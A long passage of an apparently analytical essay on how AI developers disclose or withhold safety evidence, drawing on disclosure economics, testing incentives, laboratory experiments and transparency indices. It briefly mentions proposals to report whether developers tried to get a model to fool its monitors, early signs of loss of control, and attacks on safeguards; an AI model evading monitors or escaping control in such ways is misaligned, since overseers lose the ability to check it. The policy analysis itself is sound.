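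An invented example shows how much this distrust can matter. Suppose a rival puts the chance of imminent danger at 10 percent. It is certain that a developer would issue a warning if the danger were real, but thinks the developer could find enough alarming results to issue a warning half the time even if it were not. After a warning, the rival's estimate rises only to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18 percent. If the rival could check the evidence well enough to cut the chance of a false warning from 50 percent to 5 percent, its estimate would rise to about 69 percent. A developer that issues a true warning therefore has good reason to want its rival to be able to check the evidence.

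The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. This is a problem because rivals in that position need the warning least.

Readers can verify a statement and still suspect the motive for disclosing it. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player chooses the branch of a game with the better guaranteed payoff. Her opponent truthfully reveals what he would do on the other branch, because he wants her to switch to it. The disclosure raises the payoff she is guaranteed there, so she switches, and his own payoff rises from 2 to 3. A developer would invite the same suspicion if it truthfully reported a danger in a method that its rival depended on more heavily than it did.

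Sending disclosures to a neutral recipient could help. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes that developers send early signs of loss of control to an independent working group, alongside public reports on compute, safety tests and incidents. The proposal also triggers a signal when the same kind of attack on safeguards succeeds against systems from two or more developers within one reporting period. Rivals would find it harder to dismiss evidence from several companies as one company's tactic.

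Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow the race. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a limited disaster raises each side's estimate of the danger but does not change the prize for winning. If each side rates its own chances above its rival's, the race speeds up. The paper predicts that a disaster will help only if it leads to liability or other rules that change what the racers stand to gain.

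Sharing capability findings, rather than warnings, could remove developers' reason to race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models developers that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the danger their haste creates. In an illustrative calibration, three racing developers get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research. If all of them published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace. A developer that published alone would lose its lead. There is also a serious objection to taking the model's ideal openness literally, because it would give attackers access to every finding.

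### Disclosure on condition that others disclose

A developer might accept the loss from disclosing its files if it could be sure that its rival would do the same, or at least would not exploit what it read. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study what rational parties could achieve if they could bind themselves to such conditions.

Their example is a dispute between two countries over territory. The second country knows whether its army is strong or weak, but the first does not. If the first thinks the second is probably weak, it offers too little, and the second goes to war if it is strong. A strong second country could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm its strength, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The first country would then attack that place, whereas without inspection it attacks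 neither, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong one than it would gain by attacking the right one. The strong country therefore keeps its strength secret, and unraveling fails even though inspection is free and reliable.

An AI developer with strong safeguards can face the same choice if the records that prove the safeguards are strong also show which attacks still work. Redaction would solve the problem if the proof could be separated from the details of those attacks, but in the example it cannot.

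DiGiovanni and Clifton give each party a device that reads the other party's device before deciding anything. It discloses its owner's information only if the other device is bound to disclose in return and to act as agreed. Otherwise it withholds the information and carries out a punishment. In the example, the second country would open its army to inspection only if the first had bound itself to make a fair offer and not to exploit the weak point. The punishment works partly because the party that breaks the arrangement never learns the others' secrets.

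DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, the parties can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could expect under punishment. That includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no party could do better without another doing worse. Earlier devices disclosed unconditionally, which left the punishing party open to exploitation, so they supported fewer outcomes.

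If each developer waits to see whether the other will disclose, neither ever does. One solution is for each device to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, but two developers that wrote their devices separately would then never cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead use programs that simulate each other and, with a small probability *ε*, cooperate unconditionally, which ends the chain of simulations. Cheats can exploit this unconditional cooperation, but they gain at most (1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1 of the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent if *ε* is 1 percent.

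Nobody can do this yet, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge. A party would have to show that the program it shared governs its behavior, and sharing the program could reveal the secret. They suggest that AI agents might send copies of themselves into a sealed environment, where they could read each other's code and report back only what the devices allowed. If a copy tried to send out any other information, the environment would delete its contents. Agents trained separately by different developers might still be unable to understand each other's commitments.

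Under Kolt and colleagues' voluntary scheme, developers receive others' safety reports only if they contribute their own. This is a rough version of the same idea that ordinary institutions could run, but it does not control what members do with the reports they receive. To exchange evidence that exposes weak points, two rivals would probably need an intermediary they both trusted to hold and check both files, then release an agreed summary of each at the same time.

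## When developers choose whether to test and which results to show

The models so far take a developer's evidence as given. But safety evidence comes from tests, and the developer decides whether to run them, how hard to make them and how often to repeat them. A disclosure rule can therefore change how much evidence the developer produces.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, model a seller who can test his product for free but can't prove it if he hasn't tested. Their conclusion, which they call paradoxical, is that the seller will test and disclose the result if he is free to stay silent, but may choose not to test if he must disclose whatever he finds.

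Suppose, as before, that developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and customers pay $1 a point, but that a developer now learns its own score only by testing. If customers believe that silent developers haven't tested, they pay those developers $50. A developer that tests in secret can disclose any score above 50 and hide the rest. Half the time it gets $75 on average, and the other half it still gets $50, so testing raises its average income to $62.50.

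Every developer therefore tests. Customers can work this out, so they stop attributing silence to a lack of testing, and disclosure unravels until they assume that a silent developer scored 0. A developer that skipped the test would then earn nothing. Developers disclose every result and earn $50 on average, the same as if nobody had tested.

Now suppose that a law makes developers disclose any score they obtain, and they obey. Customers can infer that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they pay it $50. If it tested, it would earn the same amount on average but could end up with more or less. A developer that dislikes risk, or that would lose a large contract if it scored below 20, does better not to test. The duty protects this developer because customers don't suspect it of hiding a bad score. Some developers might welcome a duty to disclose results if it came without a duty to test.

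### When tests cost money

If each test costs $10, developers allowed to withhold results still run it, because being able to hide bad scores is worth $12.50 to them when customers think nobody tests. They all spend $10, but the average price stays at $50. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure leads to this kind of excessive investigation, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Buyers, however, may need the freedom to keep silent. A mining company would not pay to survey land if it had to tell the owner what it had found before making an offer.

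Shavell also distinguishes information that can raise the value of what is sold from mere foreknowledge. Most safety tests produce the first kind, because a developer can fix a weakness it finds and a customer can avoid a dangerous use.

When a test costs $30, the outcome in the example depends on what customers expect. If they expect no tests, a developer that stays silent earns $50, and testing isn't worth the cost. If they expect every developer to test, a developer that stays silent earns nothing, while one that tests keeps $20 on average after paying for the test. Pavan and Tirole (2023), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, use the term "expectation conformity" for this tendency to gather as much information as others expect. So if large customers routinely asked for a particular safety test, developers might run it even without a law requiring it.

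Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) models companies whose testing costs differ and are hidden from customers. Some companies are silent because they have not tested, so companies with bad results can hide among them, as in Dye's model. Companies test more when disclosure is voluntary, and the extra tests give customers some good news they would otherwise have missed. When disclosure is mandatory, customers also learn the bad results, but companies run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, but they found no simple condition for when each one is.

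An invented example shows both outcomes. An AI model is equally likely to be harmless or to cause each customer $4 of harm. It has 100 potential customers, who value it, before counting any harm, at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10 above the cost of supplying it. At the most profitable price, the developer earns $250 if customers know that the model is harmless, $90 if they know that it is harmful and $160 if nobody knows. If the developer must disclose the result, it earns $170 on average by testing, which is only $10 more than it earns when nobody knows, so the test is worth $10 to it. If it may hide a bad result, the test is worth at least $45. The table shows the developer's profit plus its customers' gains, minus the cost of testing.

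| Cost of a test | With a duty to disclose | With freedom to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | No test, total benefit $240 | Test, total benefit $243 |
| $30 | No test, total benefit $240 | Test, total benefit $225 |

If the test costs $12, letting the developer stay silent is slightly better for society, because the developer runs a test that is worth having. If the test costs $30, that freedom leads the developer to run a test that costs more than the information is worth. All developers face the same cost in this example, so customers take silence as proof of harm. When costs differ, some bad results can stay hidden, which is a further disadvantage of voluntary disclosure.

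Polinsky and Shavell find that the two rules have the same effect if a company must compensate customers for all harm, whether or not it was careless. Customers then don't need to know the risk, and the company wants to know it to set its price. If the company must pay only when it was careless, it takes enough care to avoid paying, and the original problem returns. The result for full compensation, like Grossman's for full warranties, assumes that the company can afford to pay.

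Developers usually know something about a model before they formally test it. Engineers may, for example, have seen an early version behave badly during training. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that a duty to disclose is no longer optimal when owners already know more than buyers, and that voluntary disclosure is sometimes more efficient. A developer that has seen a worrying early sign has the most reason to skip the test. Customers who realise this will value an untested model below the average, which restores some of the pressure to test, though probably not for a danger they have never heard of.

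### Adding a duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a regulator could decide exactly which tests companies ran, it should also make them disclose the results, because a duty to disclose could no longer deter testing. Real rules require only some tests. US rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and make mattress manufacturers test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke. A rule requiring specific tests of AI models would similarly leave developers free not to test for other dangers.

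A duty to test matters most where the harm falls on people other than customers. Customers may then not pay more for a good result, so the developer has no reason to test, even if it can hide a bad one.

Where the law leaves testing optional, readers need some way to tell an untested model from one whose test results the developer is hiding. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor cannot establish that a company knows nothing, but that the state sometimes can, because it can demand documents and make employees testify under oath. Computing records might make it easier to check whether an AI developer ran a large test, but a few informal trials by one engineer may leave almost no trace.

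The same worry has come up about models that developers use inside their own companies. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has raised the concern that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, because they would then have to publish what they found (reported in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

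Charnock and colleagues reply that outside reviewers can agree to keep their findings confidential, which makes developers less averse to scrutiny. They add that European and Californian rules already require some of this information, so the remaining risk to a developer's reputation is unlikely to outweigh the need for the information. Confidential review reduces what a developer loses by finding a problem, but some loss remains if the regulator also sees the findings, because, as they concede, regulators may judge the developer's practices inadequate. Pointing to existing law doesn't resolve the concern, because a legal duty to publish can discourage self-examination just as public pressure can.

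Another part of their proposal addresses the problem more directly. It would have developers say how they have stress-tested their safeguards and whether they have tried to get a model to fool the systems that monitor it. A developer that had never tried would have to admit it or lie, so it could not present its ignorance as a clean test result.

### Choosing the test in secret

A developer that has to test may still choose an easy test. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who can run any test for free, without the reader seeing which one, and can prove only some of what it learns. In most models, such partial proof lets senders with different information send the same message, so the reader can't tell them apart. Escudé finds that this doesn't happen when the sender chooses what to learn, as long as it can prove something that would improve its position. The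 sender then chooses to learn little, and the reader ends up knowing everything the sender knows.

Escudé's worked example can describe an AI developer and a regulator. Both initially think a model has a one-in-three chance of being safe. The regulator blocks the model if it puts that chance below 40 percent, allows a limited release from 40 percent up to 80 percent, and allows a full release at 80 percent or above. The developer values a limited release at 1 and a full release at 3. It can prove only that its evidence puts the chance at 50 percent or more.

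If the regulator could see the test, the developer would choose one that passes every safe model and one in eight unsafe models. A pass would then raise the chance of safety to exactly 80 percent, and the developer would earn 1.25 on average. When the test is secret, the developer has a reason to make it slightly easier, because the model would pass more often and the developer could show the same certificate. The regulator expects this. The developer stops gaining from an easier test only when a pass implies a chance of safety of just 50 percent, the minimum that the certificate proves, which happens when the test passes every safe model and half of the unsafe ones.

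The regulator correctly infers from the certificate that there is a 50 percent chance of safety and allows a limited release, so the developer earns only 0.67 on average. Both would gain if the developer could prove which test it had run.

A stricter certificate would also help both of them. If the only provable claim were that the evidence reached 80 percent, the developer would run the harder test and earn 1.25 again. Escudé shows that a reader learns most when the sender can prove only certainty, because the sender then chooses a test that gives a definite answer. The theory assumes that tests are free and can be as accurate as the sender likes, but no real safety test could give a definite answer about an AI model.

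DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, reach a similar conclusion for tests that cost money. Sellers who choose their own tests are likely to settle on simple pass/fail certificates. A public planner could raise the standard for a pass, which would give buyers better information and reduce the money wasted on testing. In the paper's later version, *Test Design*, a monopoly certifier would set a higher standard than competing certifiers but would reduce testing to maximize its revenue. This is a reason not to leave AI safety standards to a single commercial certifier.

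### True results that mislead

Even when everyone agrees on the test, a developer can run it several times and publish the best result. Suppose a developer has ten equally safe versions of a model, and their scores on a safety test vary by chance around 70, with a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the best of ten scores is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 76.

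An auditor who checked the record of that run would find the score genuine, but a customer who thought the developer had run the test only once would overrate the model by about 6 points. On average, the best score exceeds the mean by about 0.56 standard deviations with two runs and 2.5 with a hundred. Customers who knew the number of runs could subtract this excess. If they don't know it and assume that every developer picks the best of many runs, they undervalue a developer that ran the test once. Milgrom's skeptical buyer avoided this error because he knew how many pieces of data the seller had.

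Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users vote between the answers of two anonymous AI models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) objected that some developers could test many versions there privately and publish only the score they liked. It counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately before releasing Llama 4. The platform replied that all developers were welcome to submit models, and that one developer's decision to test more often did not make the ranking unfair to another.

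That reply addresses fairness between developers, but a reader of the ranking needs to know how much chance inflated the top score. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high. Real versions differ, so the highest scorer also tends to be a better model. If the true differences were as large as the chance variation, about half of the winner's lead over the average would be real. A reader can't make even that correction without knowing how many versions the developer tried.

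A developer could remove most of the bias by choosing its best version, testing that version once on new questions, and publishing only the new score. Readers would still have to trust that the developer had not repeated the new test until it got a score it liked.

### Registering tests and counting runs

With pre-registration, a developer commits to these choices before testing. It files a dated plan with an outside body, stating which tests it will run, on which model version, with what settings and how many times, and which result it will report. The developer can't then switch to a more flattering test without readers noticing. If the plan would help attackers, the outside body can keep it private until the tests are over.

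A plan doesn't show what the developer tried before filing it, so readers also need a log of all runs, including failed and abandoned ones. If the developer keeps the log, it can leave runs out. An evaluator or testing platform that runs the tests can count them independently, but it won't see practice runs the developer does on a copy of the same questions.

Ordinary reports of AI test results rarely contain this much detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported one, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in about half of the cases. Either selective reporting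 or different settings could cause such differences, and readers cannot tell which without the missing details.

Reuel and colleagues include pre-registration and run logging in their reporting framework. But their tool collects only information likely to appear in published documents, so it leaves commitments made before a test to separate registration systems.

If an outside body logged test runs, readers could again treat a missing result as bad news. But requiring developers to publish every logged result would bring back the problem that Matthews and Postlewaite described, since a developer could avoid embarrassment by running fewer tests. A workable compromise might be to require a few registered tests, make their results public, and let developers run other tests privately. The outside body would still publish how many times each developer had run the required tests, so that a developer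 could not practice on them privately and then present one result as its only attempt.

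## Whether readers are sceptical enough: experiments and other markets

A log of test runs shows readers which results are missing, but it pressures a developer to disclose them only if readers think worse of the developer for leaving them out. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that buyers reason perfectly and so always think worse of a seller who withholds information. Economists have studied whether real people do the same in laboratory games and in markets for food, films, health insurance and restaurant meals.

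### Guessing a number that someone else can hide

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player, the sender, learned a whole number from 1 to 5 each round and either showed it to another player, the receiver, or left the message blank. The sender could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. Disclosure was free, and receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, so the experiment mainly tested how they would interpret a blank message.

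In theory, senders show every number except perhaps 1, and receivers assume that a hidden number is 1. In the experiment, senders showed favorable numbers and hid unfavorable ones, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of hidden numbers. The senders seem to have known this, since their stated beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they hid.

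A hypothetical example shows why such a pattern can last. Suppose receivers guess 2.5 on average when they see a blank. Senders with 3 or more do better to show their number, and those with 1 or 2 do better to hide it. The hidden numbers average 1.5, so receivers guess a point too high. A sender with a 2 has no reason to show it until the average guess falls below 2.

Receivers got better at judging non-disclosure when they learned after each round what the sender had withheld. With repeated feedback, disclosure eventually moved toward the full disclosure that theory predicts. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey found something similar in 1989, in auctions where the seller knew an item's value and could either reveal it or make buyers bid blind. As players gained experience, sellers came to hide mainly the values of the least valuable items.

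Readers of AI safety reports rarely get such feedback. A player in the laboratory could learn within a minute what a blank report had concealed, but a customer may never learn the result of a biological-risk test that a developer withheld. The rounds without feedback are therefore probably the better guide to how the public interprets a developer's silence.

### True reports that are hard to read

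A developer that has to report a result can still choose how to present it. In the experiment in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), the sender had to report a number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but could present it as one figure or as a string of up to 20 figures that added up to it. Unraveling ought to work here too, because if only the worst senders complicated their reports, the next worst would keep theirs simple to set themselves apart.

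That didn't happen, even though both players learned the true number, the sender's choice and the receiver's guess after every round. Senders used more than five figures in over half of their reports, including in the later rounds. They tended to send simple reports when the number was 8 or more and strings of at least 15 figures when it was 3 or less. For numbers in between, they sent these long strings about a third of the time. Complex reports helped senders because receivers guessed too high for both low and middling numbers, even in the second half of the experiment.

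Receivers might not have realized that senders complicate bad news, or they might have realized it but trusted their own arithmetic too much. A receiver who hurriedly adds up 18 figures and gets 6 could be wrong, and because long strings usually hide low numbers, she should guess somewhat below 6. If she is too sure of her sum, she won't lower her guess enough. When Jin and colleagues asked receivers directly, most of the evidence pointed to overconfidence, because receivers understood what senders were doing. *Complex Disclosure*, as published in 2022, is more cautious and presents either explanation as possible.

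A warning that companies bury bad news would help readers who had not considered this, but not those who already know it and believe they can find the bad news anyway. A short summary in a fixed format would help the second group more.

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell deliberate complexity from necessary complexity. The average annual report that US companies file with the securities regulator grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, and General Electric's for 2014 ran to 257 pages. Large companies and developers of frontier AI models both have a lot to report, so a long system card is not in itself evidence of concealment.

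### Food, films, health plans and restaurants

Sellers in real markets often disclose voluntarily, but seldom completely. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the reasons, which include the cost of disclosure, what consumers already know and sellers' strategic interests. A seller's silence alone therefore doesn't prove that buyers are too trusting. The seller's sales are better evidence, especially if they can be compared before and after a law forces it to disclose.

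Nutrition labels were voluntary on most US food products until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made them compulsory in the 1990s. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared supermarket scanner data on salad dressings from before and after the change. Before it, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not. Unraveling had therefore begun, as theory predicts, but it stopped partway even though labels were cheap and credible. The unlabeled dressings varied widely in fat content, and sales of those with the most fat fell significantly once labels were required.

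If shoppers had assumed the worst about every unlabeled dressing, compulsory labels could not have shown more fat than they expected, and the fattest dressings would not have lost sales through unwelcome surprises. The labels may also have reduced those sales by making some shoppers think about fat for the first time. But shoppers who had never thought about fat were not drawing inferences from a missing label either.

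Film distributors sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 films that had a wide US release between 2000 and 2009. They estimated that withholding a film from critics raised its US box office revenue by 20 to 30 percent compared with similar films shown to critics, and audiences tended to be disappointed afterwards. Some moviegoers apparently did not take the lack of reviews as a bad sign, even though they had plenty of chances to learn what it meant, as they could read the reviews within days of a film's opening. The estimate depends on how well the comparison accounts for other differences between the films, since distributors choose which films to withhold and may pick those whose audiences care least about critics.

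Some health plans withheld information about their quality for reasons that may have had little to do with naive buyers. Jin (2005) examined American health maintenance organizations, many of which chose not to have an independent body assess their quality of care and publish the results. Plans appeared to use disclosure to set themselves apart from competitors, and fewer disclosed in highly competitive markets. This fits the earlier argument that a seller may avoid proving it is as good as its rival because the two would then have to compete on price.

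Restaurant hygiene grading became the best-known success story for disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose afterwards, that customers became more responsive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) rechecked the fall in admissions, using more complete hospital data and a second set of records on reported illnesses, and found that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, so illness was likely to fall even without the grades. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. Their result removes the best evidence that the grades made people healthier, but it bears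 less directly on whether diners noticed them.

Grading in Los Angeles was largely compulsory, so it offers little evidence of how diners interpret a missing grade. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson et al., 2018) examines a voluntary scheme in Maricopa County, Arizona, where only 58 percent of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, but among those that earned an A, the cleanest were less likely to post than the rest. Restaurants with established reputations may leave a grade unposted to avoid looking as if they need it, a behaviour economists call *countersignalling*. A diner who assumed that every restaurant without a grade had done badly would therefore have misjudged some of the cleanest ones.

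### An experimental market for AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a version of Akerlof's used-car market with AI systems in place of cars. Their 330 online participants each made 30 decisions on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Earlier research suggested that people would be right about 55 percent of the time on their own.

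Each group faced a market in which three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and the experimenters did not tell participants how many. In each market, one group saw only the systems' names. Another also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. The bad systems with high labels had tested well despite poor training data. The table shows how often a participant who delegated would be right, calculated from these settings.

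| Bad systems out of ten | Choosing any system at random | Choosing only among systems with a high accuracy label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

A participant who expected to be right 55 percent of the time should therefore always delegate in the best market and never in the worst, with or without labels. In the middle market, she should delegate only if she could see the labels.

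Participants adjusted in the right direction but much too little. Across the groups with and without labels, they delegated about 60 percent of decisions in the best market, 48 percent in the middle one and 33 percent in the worst. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates hardly improved over the 30 rounds, although they learned after each decision whether it had been right.

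Labels had no significant effect on how often participants delegated, but they helped participants choose better systems. These better choices added about 1.2 correct answers out of ten in the best market and about 0.8 in the middle one. The gain in the worst market was too small to distinguish from chance.

Another 30 participants saw both accuracy and data quality in the worst market, so they could identify the one good system with certainty. They avoided the bad systems almost entirely, but delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions to the good one, which was right 90 percent of the time. By answering the rest themselves, they lost around a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have overrated their own judgment, wanted to stay in control or continued to distrust AI.

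The sellers in this experiment made no choices, and Erlei and colleagues decided what each group saw. A missing label therefore carried no information, so the results cannot show whether buyers would assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing. They are, however, relevant to the premise that a developer gains by looking better. If buyers who know that a system is excellent still do not use it in four out of ten decisions, a developer gains less from proving quality than the theory assumes. How much less is uncertain, because the estimate comes from 30 people doing low-stakes tasks.

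### How much skepticism unraveling needs

Unraveling can go a long way without every reader being skeptical. Take the developers from the earlier examples, with scores from 0 to 100 and free disclosure. Suppose that a share *n* of each developer's customers are naive and value a silent developer at 50, the average for all developers. The others infer correctly that everyone below the disclosure threshold *τ* is silent, so they value silence at *τ*/2. At the threshold, a developer earns the same whether it discloses or not:

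*τ* = (1 − *n*)*τ*/2 + 50*n*, so *τ* = 100*n*/(1 + *n*).

If 10 percent of customers are naive, developers below about 9 stay silent. The threshold is 20 if a quarter are naive and 33 if half are. Even if all of them are naive, developers above 50 disclose. The formula gives the same answers if every customer is partly sceptical and *n* measures how far each customer's inference falls short of the right one.

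If a quarter of customers are naive and disclosure is free, the disclosure threshold is 20, the same as with the $10 certification cost in the earlier example. With both naive customers and the certification cost, it rises to 36. The naive customers bear the loss. When disclosure is free, they pay $50 for silent developers' models that are worth $10 on average, while skeptical customers pay $10.

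But the developers who remain silent are the worst ones, and in safety they may account for most of the harm. If a single model from the remaining fifth could cause a catastrophe, getting four-fifths of developers to disclose would be a poor result, even though the same rate would be good in a market for salad dressing.

The share *n* is best understood as a share of income, not of people. A developer that earns most of its revenue from large companies has to worry about how those companies interpret its silence, even if millions of consumers never notice it.

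### Consumers, corporate buyers and regulators

Companies that buy AI models have some of the advantages that helped players in the laboratory. They buy repeatedly and can press a supplier for a particular result. Some evidence from another market suggests that professionals know more to begin with. In *That's News to Me*, Jin, Kato and List ran field experiments with sports-card traders and found that the first professional grading service gave inexperienced traders new information but added little to what experienced dealers knew. Dealers, however, can examine a card closely before buying it. A company can try an AI model on its own work, but few could tell from using it whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

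Professionals can also have good reasons not to read a disclosure. *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity* (Qu, Williams and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which players gain by anticipating one another's choices and can decide whether to analyze an extra disclosure. Investors do much the same when they try to predict where others will push a share price. They may rationally ignore a complicated disclosure depending on what they believe others will do, according to a summary of the research, *Complex disclosures can backfire, even for sophisticated investors* (University of South Florida, 2026). An investor who thinks nobody else will read a 200-page safety report has less to gain from reading it. Investors may therefore be a weak source of pressure even though they are skilled readers of accounts.

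Corporate buyers' scepticism may not help other readers. A large customer can often see a developer's test results under a confidentiality agreement. The developer has then satisfied its most sceptical reader and has no more reason than before to publish the results.

A regulator is responsible for dangers to the public as well as to buyers. It also deals with the same few developers every year and may have the power to find out later what they withheld, so it is better placed than most readers to get the feedback that taught laboratory players to distrust non-disclosure. This is an inference from regulators' position, because they did not take part in these experiments. The staff of a small office with hundreds of pages to read could be as overconfident as the receivers who added up strings of figures.

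A regulator could also help other readers by requiring short summaries in a standard form, which is close to what Erlei and colleagues recommend for ordinary users of AI. It could also publish what developers had withheld in the past, once the details were no longer dangerous, to give customers and investors some of the feedback they now lack.

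## What AI developers have disclosed without being forced

AI developers voluntarily publish long system cards, test scores and safety policies, but disclosure has not unraveled. Most don't disclose how much compute they used or what data they trained on, several disclose less than they did in 2024, and a few publish very little. The reasons for withholding seem to differ by type of information.

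### A falling transparency score

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers of foundation models (general-purpose models that other products build on). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points, one for each piece of information a company might disclose. Two researchers scored every point independently and agreed 89 percent of the time. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

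The latest fall in the average score overstates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 points unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored 21.5 on average. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been 49, so adding them accounts for about half of the drop.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Among the six companies that the index has covered every year, these two ranked highest in 2023 and now rank lowest. Under the unraveling argument, a company that has started to disclose has no reason to stop unless the drawbacks of disclosure have grown or the benefits have shrunk.

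Taking part in the index is voluntary. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies that the researchers contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 percent a year earlier. The seven companies that submitted reports scored about 54 on average, while the other six, whose reports the researchers compiled from public sources, averaged 25. Companies with more to show are probably more willing to take part, and preparing a report probably leads companies to publish more, but the scores can't show which matters more.

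The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, although one company that declined told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, they are like the sellers described earlier whose buyers make only coarse decisions.

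### Training compute and data

The table gives the share of points that selected companies earned on four topics.

| Company | Compute | How it acquired its data | What the data contains | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 25% | 0% | 60% |
| Google | 11% | 33% | 0% | 20% |
| Meta | 22% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 8% | 0% | 60% |
| xAI | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
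| Average of all 13 | 26% | 31% | 15% | 32% |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used for the final training run. Wan and colleagues point out that developers are least open about the models that probably used the most compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, similarly reports that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes, training time or parameter counts, the usual measure of model size, for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Fudan University's summary of the survey adds that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

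Outsiders can fill part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models that this research group estimates were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold. Where a developer gives a model's size and the amount of data, or the hardware and the training time, Epoch can calculate compute from those. Otherwise it has to work backwards from how well the model does on standard tests, which is much less direct. Even the hardware is often unknown. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that Epoch reports training hardware for only 38 percent of the closed models in its database of notable models, and that the share of developers who report it themselves must be lower still. (Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models.)

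Wan and colleagues attribute this secrecy to companies' concern that disclosure could hurt them. Companies may see their computing resources as a competitive advantage, and copyright lawsuits discourage them from saying what they trained on. But Wan and colleagues conclude that each company's own choice matters more than these general pressures, because IBM disclosed everything on these topics while others disclosed nothing.

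That conclusion may not follow, because the same disclosure can hurt one company far more than another. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million. A frontier developer could learn little from such a model's details, but IBM might learn a lot from OpenAI's. Bertomeu and colleagues' model of private costs would predict this variation.

Developers could also be withholding compute figures because readers would interpret them differently. A customer may take a large training run as a sign of an able model, while a regulator sees a model that needs closer supervision, so unraveling may never start. A developer that fears being copied should be willing to publish the figures for old models once rivals have caught up, but one that worries about how different readers will react may not be. The index can't show which explanation fits better because it scores only each company's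 current flagship model.

### Capability scores without safety scores

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests.

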